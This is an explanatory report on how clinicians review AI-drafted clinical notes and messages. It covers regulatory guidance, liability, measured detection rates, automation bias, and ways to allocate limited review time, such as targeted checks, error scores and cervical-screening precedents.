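The notice also doesn't determine whether the software is a medical device. Under FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations directly to patients meets the definition of a device, although FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Having a clinician review the draft before sending it may therefore change how both state and federal rules apply to the software.

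### What guidance on scribes expects

The strictest expectations for visit notes come from health services, privacy regulators and professional bodies. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from such organisations. Thirteen dealt directly with AI scribes, and the rest covered related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and public-sector AI.

In the 13 scribe documents, AI text generally remains a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. Atiku calls this convention the "drafting fiction", by analogy with a legal fiction and without implying deception. Everyone treats the text as provisional until a recognised act, here the clinician's approval, makes it part of the record.

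The documents apply this idea differently. Ontario's privacy commissioner requires that AI-generated health information be "reviewed for accuracy" before it enters the record. The software should mark unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Manitoba's health service wants AI-written notes to carry a label naming the scribe. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health asks clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

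Clinicians who are told to review a note before it is filed can't check only a sample, because the instruction applies to every note. Taken literally, the Australasian wording also requires an exhaustive check of each note, since a clinician can't confirm that a note is complete without looking for omissions. A clinician with 20 notes a day is unlikely to have time for that.

The guidance rarely explains how clinicians should manage the required checks. Atiku found that the documents assign the check to the clinician but leave open whether to compare the note with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's account. Few scribe documents state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time. Most also don't assign anyone the extra work that arises when a patient refuses to be recorded, although Saskatchewan's checklist includes a question about whether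 staff are available to take notes by hand.

Atiku reports that under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, the adopting organisation should also appoint a clinical safety officer, complete a safety case and a hazard log, and monitor the product. The guidance warns of automation bias. NHS England considers software that only produces an easily verified transcript unlikely to be a medical device, but generative AI that summarises likely to be one. NHS Scotland is firmer, holding that summarising scribes should be at least Class I devices and often Class II.

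A testing report from the South West Healthcare Centre of Digital Excellence, which tried several scribes for the English health service, gives reasons for both kinds of duty. The testers found errors in summaries from every product and concluded that clinicians must always check them before saving. They also found that a scribe's accuracy changed over time as its supplier updated the algorithms. A hospital that tested its scribe only before launch might therefore miss a later decline.

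In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance that also asks hospitals to monitor their AI tools after deployment. Sampling suits this kind of monitoring. Auditing 50 notes a month, for example, can help a hospital monitor a tool, but it doesn't replace the clinician's review of the other notes.

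Atiku's coding method limits how far his study's main finding reaches. He coded the documents alone and reports no check by a second person. His first pass recorded 714 instances of a document addressing a topic, and he removed 344 of them when he reread the sources. The second reading makes the final results more credible, but it also shows how much the coding depends on judgement.

The choice of documents matters more. Atiku excluded advice from membership bodies, including the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association, because they have no regulatory authority over their members. Yet such bodies may well provide practical advice on how to check a note. He also kept the information sheet from the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, although it is a membership organisation too. The finding therefore applies to mostly official documents and doesn't show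 that clinicians lack usable advice. As Atiku says, the study also can't show whether hospitals follow the guidance.

Within those limits, the gap he describes is easy to recognise, because the quoted instructions give a required result but no method for reaching it. He recommends that future guidance specify which source clinicians should use for comparison and when, and that hospitals include review time in the business case for a scribe. A hospital could write its own standard now, for example by asking clinicians to check every drug and dose against the medication list and to use the transcript only for points they don't remember.

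### Who answers for a missed error

Supporters of universal sign-off want one identifiable person to answer for each note. For a visit note, that person knows the patient and was in the room. The arrangement is also familiar, since doctors have long signed notes they dictated or built from templates. New Zealand's medical council points out that a doctor's registration can't be transferred to an AI system.

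Critics reply that a signature can shift the blame without improving the check. They use the terms "moral crumple zone" and "liability sink" for a person blamed for failures in a system they barely controlled. In a related proposal, *Oversight asymmetry* suggests asking, before a tool goes into use, whether the particular person who must check an output has the knowledge, time and authority to do so. A doctor signing their own visit note at the end of a quiet clinic might have all three, but a doctor approving a summary of a stay on another ward might lack the knowledge, however much time they had.

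The evidence behind this criticism is thin. *Oversight asymmetry* draws on 64 Reddit threads, and its findings about AI documentation come mainly from four threads in two communities. Atiku is also an author of that paper and of the Reddit study of verification budgets, so the three works aren't independent. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on the posts, because a reviewer without access to the source can't verify a claim, whatever the reviewer has signed.

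The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Supporters are mainly concerned with who is accountable, and critics with whether the review finds errors. A hospital can keep the signature for accountability and still need other checks to find errors. Experiments can measure how many errors signing clinicians catch, but someone would still need to answer for the record even if clinicians caught few.

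The official documents tend to place liability on clinicians and hospitals. According to Atiku, NHS England raises possible liability under a non-delegable duty of care, which an organisation can't escape by giving the task to someone else. The South West testers say that in England, liability for a non-compliant product falls on the organisation that deploys it or the individual who uses it. Vendors may also try to limit their own liability. Ontario's commissioner tells health organisations to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since health care usually is one.

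These statements come from regulators and testers, and a court could divide responsibility differently among the clinician, the hospital and the vendor. If a clinician signs an attestation like the one in Stanford's emergency notes without reading the draft, the attestation is false and could make a missed error harder to defend. Before adopting a lighter check, a hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether its cover depends on a clinician reviewing every output.

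### Classifying four outputs

Suppose a hospital uses AI for four tasks: drafting visit notes, drafting replies to patients, summarising charts for clinicians and flagging suspected stroke patients who may qualify for transfer to a specialist centre. The table shows how the rules treat each output. No hospital is subject to all of these rules, so a real classification would use only those that apply where the hospital operates.

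| Output | Main rule | Human check of each output | Would sampling be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Scribe guidance, such as Ontario's | A clinician reviews the note for accuracy before it enters the record | No |
| Patient message | California's AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider reads and reviews it, or the message carries a notice | Only if every unread message carries the notice |
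| Internal chart summary | FDA's test of independent review | None specified, but the clinician must be able to review the basis of any recommendation | Yes, under FDA's guidance alone |
| Stroke-transfer flag | FDA's device rules and, later, Article 14 in the EU | No fixed check in FDA's guidance or Article 14, which asks for proportionate oversight | Not settled, and hard to justify for urgent transfers |

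The chart summary has the lightest requirement only while it stays internal. If a clinician copies a paragraph from it into a visit note, that paragraph needs the same review as the rest of the note. A doctor who uses the summary to treat a patient is still professionally responsible for the decision.

The transfer flag closely matches one of FDA's examples, in which software uses a radiologist's findings and other patient information to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. FDA classes that software as a device because it gives a specific, time-critical directive. Having a doctor confirm each flag wouldn't change the classification, since FDA assumes the doctor has too little time to review the basis for the flag. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor for FDA clearance and evidence of accuracy before spending money on extra reviewers.

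In the EU, the same flag could fall under Article 14 from August 2028 as a medical device, or from December 2027 if it counts as emergency triage under Annex III. In the United States, the FDA might regulate a flag for a planned transfer to a rehabilitation ward more lightly, because it resembles the agency's chronic back pain example. Regulators can also suspend a rule for a trial, as Utah did for its prescription renewals.

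Under guidance like Ontario's, the physician with 20 notes and 30 minutes to check them can't sign any of them unread. That leaves an average of 90 seconds per note, so unless the hospital adds time, checking one note more closely means spending less time on the others.

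## Measuring what a reviewer catches

Rules that require a clinician to review every note assume that the review finds errors. The signature can't confirm this, because a clinician who checked every line and one who read nothing both sign in the same place. To judge whether review works, a hospital needs to know the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct or stop. The number that get through is:

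errors remaining = wrong outputs × (1 − detection rate)

Hospitals don't routinely record either number on the right. Someone has to measure them, either by planting known errors or by asking an independent panel to re-check outputs that clinicians have already signed.

### Planting errors in outputs

An evaluator can measure what reviewers catch by planting errors in some outputs, mixing these with unaltered ones and counting how many errors the reviewers fix. The evaluator knows how many errors they planted, so nobody has to search for the missed ones to calculate the share caught. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the software's real errors, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully. Invented cases are safer than live care, where someone would have to remove every missed error before it reached a patient.

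A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. If they catch 60 of 200, the interval runs from about 24% to 37%. Both intervals treat each error as an independent trial. If only five reviewers handled all the errors, the real uncertainty would be larger, because one careless reviewer could account for many of the misses.

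Biro and colleagues used this method in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Primary-care physicians answered patient messages using AI-drafted replies, which they could edit. Some drafts contained errors, and physicians missed two-thirds of these drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. Even so, 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

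The detection rate was therefore about a third. If physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts and sent about 40% unedited, they must have edited roughly a quarter without fixing the error.

The one-third figure is a rough estimate, since the counts suggest only about 20 participants. The physicians may also have been less careful than in their own clinics, because they didn't know the invented patients and no one could be harmed. But in a real clinic, physicians check their inboxes amid interruptions and with patients waiting, which could make detection worse.

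### Re-checking signed notes

A panel can measure how many of the software's own errors reviewers catch in ordinary work if the hospital keeps the recording, the AI draft and the signed note. The panel uses the recording to find the errors in the draft, then counts how many remain in the signed note. This takes much longer than planting errors, because the panel has to read every note and most contain few serious errors.

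O'Kane and colleagues write that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This widely cited result comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which used notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016, long before AI scribes were common. The percentages are the share of notes with at least one significant error.

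At the two US health organisations in the study, software turned each dictation into text. A professional transcriptionist then edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. For 217 notes, the researchers made their own transcripts from the audio and compared them with the text at each stage. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's interpretation and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

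| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Two people reviewed each note, first a transcriptionist and then a physician. The transcriptionist's edit cut the number of notes with a significant error by 77%, and the physician's review cut the remaining number by 47%. The overall drop from 63.6% to 7.8% isn't evidence for relying on a single quick look by a busy clinician, because most of it came from a professional whose job was to edit the text.

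The 47% is a better guide to what a signing physician catches, but it may be too low or too high for a physician who works alone. The errors that a transcriptionist missed were probably harder to see than average, and physicians may have read less carefully because they knew someone had already corrected the text.

Some physicians apparently read very little of the notes they sign. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave question marks and blanks for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found these marks in 16 of the signed notes, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note recorded a "grown mass" where the physician had dictated "groin mass".

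The study also shows that people who are looking for errors miss some. Two annotators independently marked up the same 33 notes and found 329 errors between them, but only 171 of those were on both lists. Most of the rest were minor changes to ordinary English words.

The overlap between two independent checkers gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Multiplying their two totals and dividing by the number of errors they have in common estimates the total number of errors. If each annotator found about 250 errors and 171 were the same, the estimated total is 250 × 250 ÷ 171, or about 365. Together they found about 329, so both missed about 36. The true number would be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to find. A hospital that uses a single reviewer will therefore undercount the errors in its signed notes.

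### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

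Wrong advice also misled physicians trained to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

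Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors had no effect on the other three, the drop on the affected cases could be about 28 points.

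The trial had no group without AI, so the loss of good advice may explain part of the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Together, these studies are good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but they measure diagnosis and image reading, so their percentages are not detection rates for errors in notes.

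Reviewers can do better when they are shown where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations were wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, the trial can't separate their effects.

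People monitoring a system that is usually right also gradually become less watchful and may miss the few errors it makes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls this vigilance decrement. O'Kane and colleagues cite tests in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes were hallucinations, and 44% of those could have caused major harm. At those rates, about one sentence in 155 is a hallucination that could cause major harm.

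The experiments on wrong advice don't reproduce that experience. Half the cases in the trials with flawed ChatGPT advice contained an error, as did 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions. Participants had many chances to notice that the software was unreliable, so the results may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch from a tool that is wrong once a day. Researchers could test this by varying how often they plant errors and checking whether the detection rate falls as errors become rarer. A hospital that tests its own staff should be careful too, because planting many errors can put reviewers on alert.

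Fluent writing can hide a mistake. Speech-recognition software sometimes produced obvious nonsense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial high resolution anoscopy". It also changed "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" to "adequate evaluation", which reads well but reverses the meaning. A language model writes nearly all its errors in good clinical prose. Preston and colleagues give the example of a scribe that turns a tentative discussion into a definite plan. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI text worsens automation bias, so that effect is plausible but unproven.

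Reviewers rely on memory to notice omissions, and the software may weaken that memory. AHRQ points to the generation effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. Clinicians who let a scribe write their notes may therefore remember less about their patients. AHRQ presents this as a concern and gives no measurements from clinics. The dictation study fits the idea only loosely. Missing words made up 34.7% of the errors in the software drafts and 40.5% of those in the signed notes, but most were unimportant.

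### What a reviewer is equipped to notice

Even an attentive reviewer can't find an error without access to the relevant facts. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (October 2026) examines this problem in the discharge of newborns from hospital. Whether a baby is ready to go home depends partly on the medical record, but also on what nurses have observed at the bedside over several days and whether the parents have learned to give the care the baby needs.

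Suppose software drafts a child's discharge summary stating that the parents are confident with tube feeding. A doctor can confirm from the chart that someone taught them, but a nurse may have watched them struggle with it the night before. The doctor could check the sentence carefully against the record, find nothing that contradicts it, and still sign a false statement.

"Oversight asymmetry" is the study's term for cases where a reviewer lacks the knowledge, time or authority that a check requires. A serious shortage of any one can be enough. But a difficult task or an AI error doesn't prove such a shortage, and a reviewer who can't make the final decision may still provide good oversight if they can refer a problem to someone who can.

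Source links and explanations help only reviewers who have the expertise, time and authority to use them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

The researchers didn't observe any AI-assisted discharges, so all this still needs to be tested. But it does suggest a better way to plant errors. A hospital could put one error in the list of medicines, where checking the chart would reveal it, and another in the account of the parents' training, where only the nurse or the family could reveal it. If doctors caught most of the medicine errors and almost none of the others, a single average would hide the difference.

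### Why editing rates mislead

Hospitals often have data on how much clinicians change AI drafts, but these data are an unreliable measure of review. A clinician may leave a note unedited because it is correct or because they didn't read it. About 37% of the drafts at Capio had no recorded edit.

An editing rate is a poor measure of how many errors a reviewer catches. If 5% of drafts contain an error and clinicians edit only to correct errors, a perfect reviewer leaves 95% of drafts unedited, while someone who reads nothing leaves 100%. Edits for style and completeness would easily obscure that five-point difference. In the dictation study, physicians made stylistic changes to 33% of notes and added information to 27%.

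An edited note isn't necessarily correct either, as the message simulation showed, and the size of the edit doesn't help much in judging whether it is. Edit distance, a common measure, counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final version. Correcting "adequate" to "inadequate" counts as one word, while rearranging a paragraph may count as 50 without changing a fact.

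Researchers can learn more by reading the edits. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the finished versions of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used AI scribes from two vendors. Comparing the versions word by word, the researchers found 1,804 changes in 314 sections, or about six per section. They grouped these changes into 713 edits and coded each by subject.

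Most edits concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40% of them, symptoms in 30% and medicines in 27%. Clinicians changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", and a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. They also softened claims, for example from "due to" to "likely due to".

These examples are good evidence that some clinicians read closely enough to correct doses and diagnoses. They don't give a detection rate, because Guo and colleagues selected only notes with edits and didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. Many of the edits may also have added detail that the specialty needs rather than corrected an error. To measure how often clinicians catch errors, the researchers would have to include unedited notes and compare all the notes with recordings of the visits.

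Time to signature is also an unreliable measure of review. In the dictation study, physicians signed notes a median of more than 23 hours after the notes were returned, with a range of zero minutes to 146 days. Most of that time was presumably waiting. A signature within seconds of a long note's arrival is a reason for concern, but a signature the next day doesn't mean the physician spent longer reading.

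### Reviewers who were in the room

Supporters of clinician review can fairly object that the experiments leave out its main advantage, the clinician's knowledge of the patient. Physicians who handle messages from invented patients have no visit to remember. A clinician who was in the room may notice at once that the software recorded the wrong knee, and is well placed to make edits like those at Irvine, such as the corrected doses.

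But personal knowledge doesn't guarantee a good review. The physicians in the dictation study were checking their own words, and about half the notes that reached them with a significant error still had one after they signed. The delay before signing may have reduced their advantage. Preston and colleagues argue that neither training nor accountability seems to solve overreliance, and that employers have to design the work so that people can review properly. The trial in Pakistan is consistent with this, although it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little.

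Another objection is that notes written by people also contain errors, so the fair comparison is between signed AI notes and notes that clinicians wrote themselves. The studies of dictation come closest to making it, with mixed results:

| Comparison | Speech recognition | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words, unedited draft against typed notes | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| Errors per 100 words, signed note against typed notes | 0.3 | 0.45 |
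| Breast-imaging reports with a major error, against conventional dictation | 23% | 4% |

Zhou and colleagues measured the dictated notes but took the figure for typed notes from their earlier study, so the samples differ. They cite Basma and colleagues for the imaging reports, and those percentages aren't adjusted for other differences between the groups. The signed notes compare well with typed ones, but two reviewers had checked them, and an average over all words is a poor measure of serious errors.

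In the comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI notes omitted less but invented more, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care notes. An AI scribe could therefore improve a record that used to have large gaps, even if reviewers miss some of its errors. A hospital could test this by having a panel check signed AI notes and clinician-written notes against recordings of the visits, without telling the panel which are which. If the AI notes contained fewer serious errors, the hospital could keep the scribe even if clinicians caught only a third of the scribe's mistakes.

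### Errors left in 1,000 notes

If an AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes, 50 of them contain one serious error each, and a clinician signs them all, a 30% detection rate leaves 35 serious errors undetected, while an 80% rate leaves 10. The detection rate in the message simulation was close to 30%, and the transcriptionists' rate with dictated notes was close to 80%.

| Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Share of signed notes with an error |
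|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 35 | 3.5% |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |

A physician who signs 20 notes a day signs 1,000 in 50 working days. If the physician catches 30% of serious errors, one enters the record about every day and a half, compared with about once a week if the physician catches 80%.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it might seem. If the first reviewer catches 80% of 50 errors, ten remain, and a second who catches 30% of those leaves seven. The real number would probably be higher, because the errors that get past a good reviewer tend to be the difficult ones.

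Better software can achieve as much as better review, as long as clinicians keep paying attention. If the software makes 50 serious errors per 1,000 notes and reviewers catch 80% of them, ten remain in the record. Reviewers who catch only 30% would leave about the same number if the software made 14 errors instead of 50. But if the vendor cuts errors from 50 to 15 and reviewers who caught 80% then relax until they catch only 30%, about ten errors still remain.

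## Choosing between a quick look at everything and a close look at some

A hospital with a fixed number of reviewer minutes can give every output a short look (a quick universal check) or give a longer look to outputs selected by a rule or a score (a targeted check). Quick checks miss many errors, while targeted checks find most of the errors in the selected outputs but none in the others. Which policy catches more errors depends on how many more errors reviewers find with extra time and how well the hospital can predict which outputs are wrong.

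### The allocation rule

A check prevents harm only if the output is wrong, the error would hurt someone and the reviewer finds it. Multiplying these factors gives the harm that a check can be expected to prevent, and dividing by its length allows a comparison between long and short checks:

harm prevented per minute = (chance of error × harm if missed × detection rate) ÷ minutes

The hospital should do the checks with the highest values first and work down the list until the minutes run out, because a minute of a higher-value check always prevents more harm than a minute of a lower-value one.

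The table applies the rule to four checks. All inputs are assumptions, and a harm of 1 is the harm from a typical error in a visit note.

| Check | Chance of error | Harm if missed | Detection rate | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge medicines against the orders | 10% | 5 | 60% | 3 | 0.100 |
| Chart summary against the record | 20% | 3 | 40% | 10 | 0.024 |
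| Quick look at a visit note | 5% | 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.015 |
| Quick look at a message about an appointment | 5% | 0.2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.010 |

The chart summary is the output most likely to be wrong, but the medicine list comes first for checking because its errors do more harm and it takes less time to check. Harm is the hardest input to estimate. A hospital can still rank its checks usefully with rough ratios, such as treating a wrong discharge medicine as about five times as bad as a typical error in a note.

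A reviewer can also use the rule to decide when to keep reading an output. Suppose a reviewer finds 30% of errors in one minute and 80% in five. The first minute adds 30 percentage points, and each of the next four adds an average of 12.5. If two outputs are equally likely to be wrong and would do equal harm if they were, a minute on an unread one is therefore worth 2.4 times as much as another minute on one the reviewer has already looked at. The longer check is the better use of time only when an output's chance of error multiplied by its harm is more than 2.4 times the same product for the outputs that would otherwise get a quick look.

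### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and 1,000 minutes of reviewer time. All errors are equally harmful. A one-minute check catches an error 30% of the time, close to the rate for physicians in the message simulation, and a five-minute check catches it 80% of the time. If the hospital also has a score that ranks outputs by their chance of error, perhaps from an automated checker, suppose the 200 highest-scoring outputs contain 60% of the errors. These numbers are all assumptions.

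| Policy | Errors in the outputs reviewed | Errors found | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute on each of the 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Five minutes on each of 200 chosen at random | 10 | 8 | 42 |
| Five minutes on each of the 200 with the highest scores | 30 | 24 | 26 |

Close reading of a random sample is the worst of these policies for catching errors, even though each check is much better. Close reading wins only if the score is good enough. For these two policies, which use the same number of minutes, the break-even point is:

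share of errors the score must gather = quick detection rate ÷ close detection rate

Here that is 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 37.5%. If the top 200 outputs contain more than 37.5% of the errors, the targeted check finds more than the quick one.

The better choice can change with the quick check's detection rate. If a one-minute check detects 50% of errors, it finds 25, slightly more than the targeted check, and the break-even point rises to 62.5%. A test with only 50 planted errors may be too small to show which check is better, since an interval of 19% to 44% for the quick detection rate puts the break-even point anywhere from 24% to 55%.

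The totals also don't show which errors each policy misses. Quick checks miss subtle errors across all the outputs, because no output gets enough time. Targeted checks leave 800 outputs unread, so they miss most errors of the kinds the score doesn't detect.

Suppose 20 of the 50 errors are omissions and the score responds only to unsupported claims. The top 200 outputs would then contain about four of the omissions, the same as a random selection. They could also contain 26 of the 30 unsupported claims, so they would still hold 60% of all errors. The close check would find about 21 unsupported claims but only three omissions. Quick checks could find 15 unsupported claims and no omissions. A hospital that worries about omissions would have to count them separately, because neither method's total would show how few were found.

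### What cervical screening laboratories chose

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer faced the same choice long before AI scribes existed. A screener examines a slide of cells under a microscope, and a second look at slides reported as normal can catch abnormalities the screener missed. A laboratory could re-examine 10% of those slides in full or look briefly at all of them.

UK laboratories chose to look quickly at every slide that the first screener had considered negative or inadequate. *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) reports that experts first proposed this method, called rapid re-screening, for routine quality control in 1995, with 60 seconds for each slide. The experts preferred it to close re-screening of 10% of slides because studies had found it as sensitive in preventing missed abnormalities. By 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used some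 form of it.

A random 10% of slides contains about 10% of the missed abnormalities, so even a perfect close check of those slides can find no more than that. A quick look at every slide does better if it catches more than 10% of the missed abnormalities.

The quick look found few abnormalities for the work it took. Schenck's *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing. A metaanalysis* combined 14 studies and found that rapid review identified extra abnormalities in 0.18% of slides and high-grade ones, which are more serious, in 0.02%. At a minute per slide, finding one high-grade abnormality means reviewing about 5,000 slides over 83 hours. A laboratory may still think this time well spent because a missed high-grade abnormality can lead to cancer, but it would be far too long to spend finding a misspelt street name in a clinic letter.

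Laboratories in Wales found that some reviewers spent longer on each slide than others, and at least two laboratories tested whether reviewers noticed abnormal slides by mixing in known examples. The Welsh programme later standardised the procedure. A hospital that tells clinicians to take a quick look at every note could expect similar variation unless it specifies how long they should take and what they should look for.

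Wales moved towards targeted checking once it had software to select the slides. From October 2012 it used a system that analyses images of the cells, and only about 20% of the samples that the system identifies as negative need a manual check before the laboratory issues a report. The change made sense because the laboratories could now select slides more effectively than by choosing them at random.

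Quick checks may work less well on notes than on slides. A slide contains all the evidence the reviewer needs, but a note doesn't include the conversation it came from.

### How well a score can gather errors

A score works best when errors are concentrated in outputs that share a recognisable feature. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, studied such a case at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. A language model read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided at each change of drugs whether the patient had begun a new line of therapy. Researchers use these decisions to select comparable patients for studies, so mistakes would affect research before they affected patient care.

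The model disagreed with clinicians on 56 of 780 decisions. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but about 34% of the errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of the decisions and only 5.4% of the errors. Close review of transplant cases would therefore find far more errors per decision than review of drug-class switches.

Oni and colleagues turned this pattern into a score that improves as clinicians review more patients. Software groups each drug change with similar ones, such as drugs added, removed or repeated. For each group, it estimates how often clinicians will overturn a particular kind of decision by the model:

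chance of error = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (decisions reviewed + 4)

The starting estimate of the chance that a clinician would overturn a decision depends on how consistently clinicians have decided similar cases. If it is 20% and counts as four reviews, and clinicians have overturned five of ten such decisions, the new estimate is (5 + 0.8) ÷ 14, or 41%. The starting estimate matters less as reviews accumulate. The software then multiplies the chances that each decision in a patient's history is right, and sends the patients with the lowest results to a clinician.

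The researchers tested the method by simulation, revealing the clinicians' existing decisions as if the review were happening for the first time. They measured how many patients the clinicians would have to review before at most 5% of the whole group still had an uncorrected error.

| How the next patients are chosen | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's own confidence | 62.2% |
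| By the score based on past reviews | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The model's own confidence was a poor guide to which patients to review, partly because it rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 on 96% of its decisions. The score based on past reviews was a much better guide. After clinicians had used it to review 28 patients in a group of 100, about 10 or 11 of the other 72 still had an error, compared with about 21 or 22 under random review.

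Even so, the better score left clinicians with nearly half the patients to review. Around 30% of patients had at least one wrong decision, so there were many errors to remove. The simulation also repeatedly drew groups of 100 from the same 136 patients, so the comparison between methods is fairly convincing for these patients but is weak evidence of how the score would perform elsewhere.

Clinical notes would be a harder test of the method because they can go wrong in many ways, whereas treatment histories contain a limited number of recurring patterns. The method also depends on a clinician confirming or reversing each decision they review, so a clinic that tried it on notes would need reviewers to record which claims they had checked as well as which they had changed.

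A model's confident errors are especially hard to select for review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested scores for choosing which AI answers to financial questions to review when reviewers had time to check only 20% of them. Scores based on the model's output selected only 7–25% of the confident errors. A random 20% of the answers would include about 20% of these errors, so the weakest of these scores did worse than chance. Probes, which look for signs of error in the model's internal calculations, selected 26–40%.

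Only the top of the probes' range exceeds the 37.5% break-even point in the worked example. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover only confident errors and come from finance. But confident errors are the kind a clinician is likely to meet in a fluent note. A hospital that buys a scribe may have no access to the model's internal calculations, so it should ask the vendor what share of real errors falls in the highest-scoring fifth of outputs, then repeat the test on its own notes.

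### When the reviewer can't fix the error

The allocation rule assumes that a reviewer who finds an error can do something about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, drop this assumption. They propose ranking outputs by:

review value = (risk × correctability × impact) ÷ cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, impact is how serious the error would be, and cost is the effort of reviewing the answer. Correctability, which Park and colleagues call "intervention affordance", is high when the evidence clearly shows what is wrong and there is only one obvious correction. A number miscopied from a table has high correctability, while a claim that applies a finding too broadly has low correctability because the reviewer may have to work out how far the finding applies.

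The researchers, from the company Tynapse in Seoul, tested the formula on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They planted errors in half of the answers and left the other half correct, in a similar style. The budget covered 20% of the answers. They ranked the answers once by risk alone and once by review value, with the same cost for every answer.

| Result at a 20% budget, where lower is better | Risk alone | Review value |
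|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Share of wrong answers remaining after repair | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Unreviewed errors, weighted by impact | 0.549 | 0.668 |

The share of wrong answers left unreviewed barely separates the two rankings because both are close to the lowest share possible. A 20% budget allows 144 reviews, so even if every one went to a wrong answer, 216 of the 360 wrong answers would remain unreviewed, a share of 0.600.

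The rankings differed in which wrong answers they selected. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 answers that the benchmark's rules could repair, while ranking by review value selected about 102. Park and colleagues counted an error as repaired only if the dataset provided a definite correction. No human reviewer took part, and rejecting an answer that was wrong but hard to fix earned no credit.

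The formula achieved this by skipping errors that were more serious or harder to correct. The researchers set the correctability and impact values themselves, and the results for each type of error closely follow those values.

| Planted error | Correctability | Impact | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50.0% |
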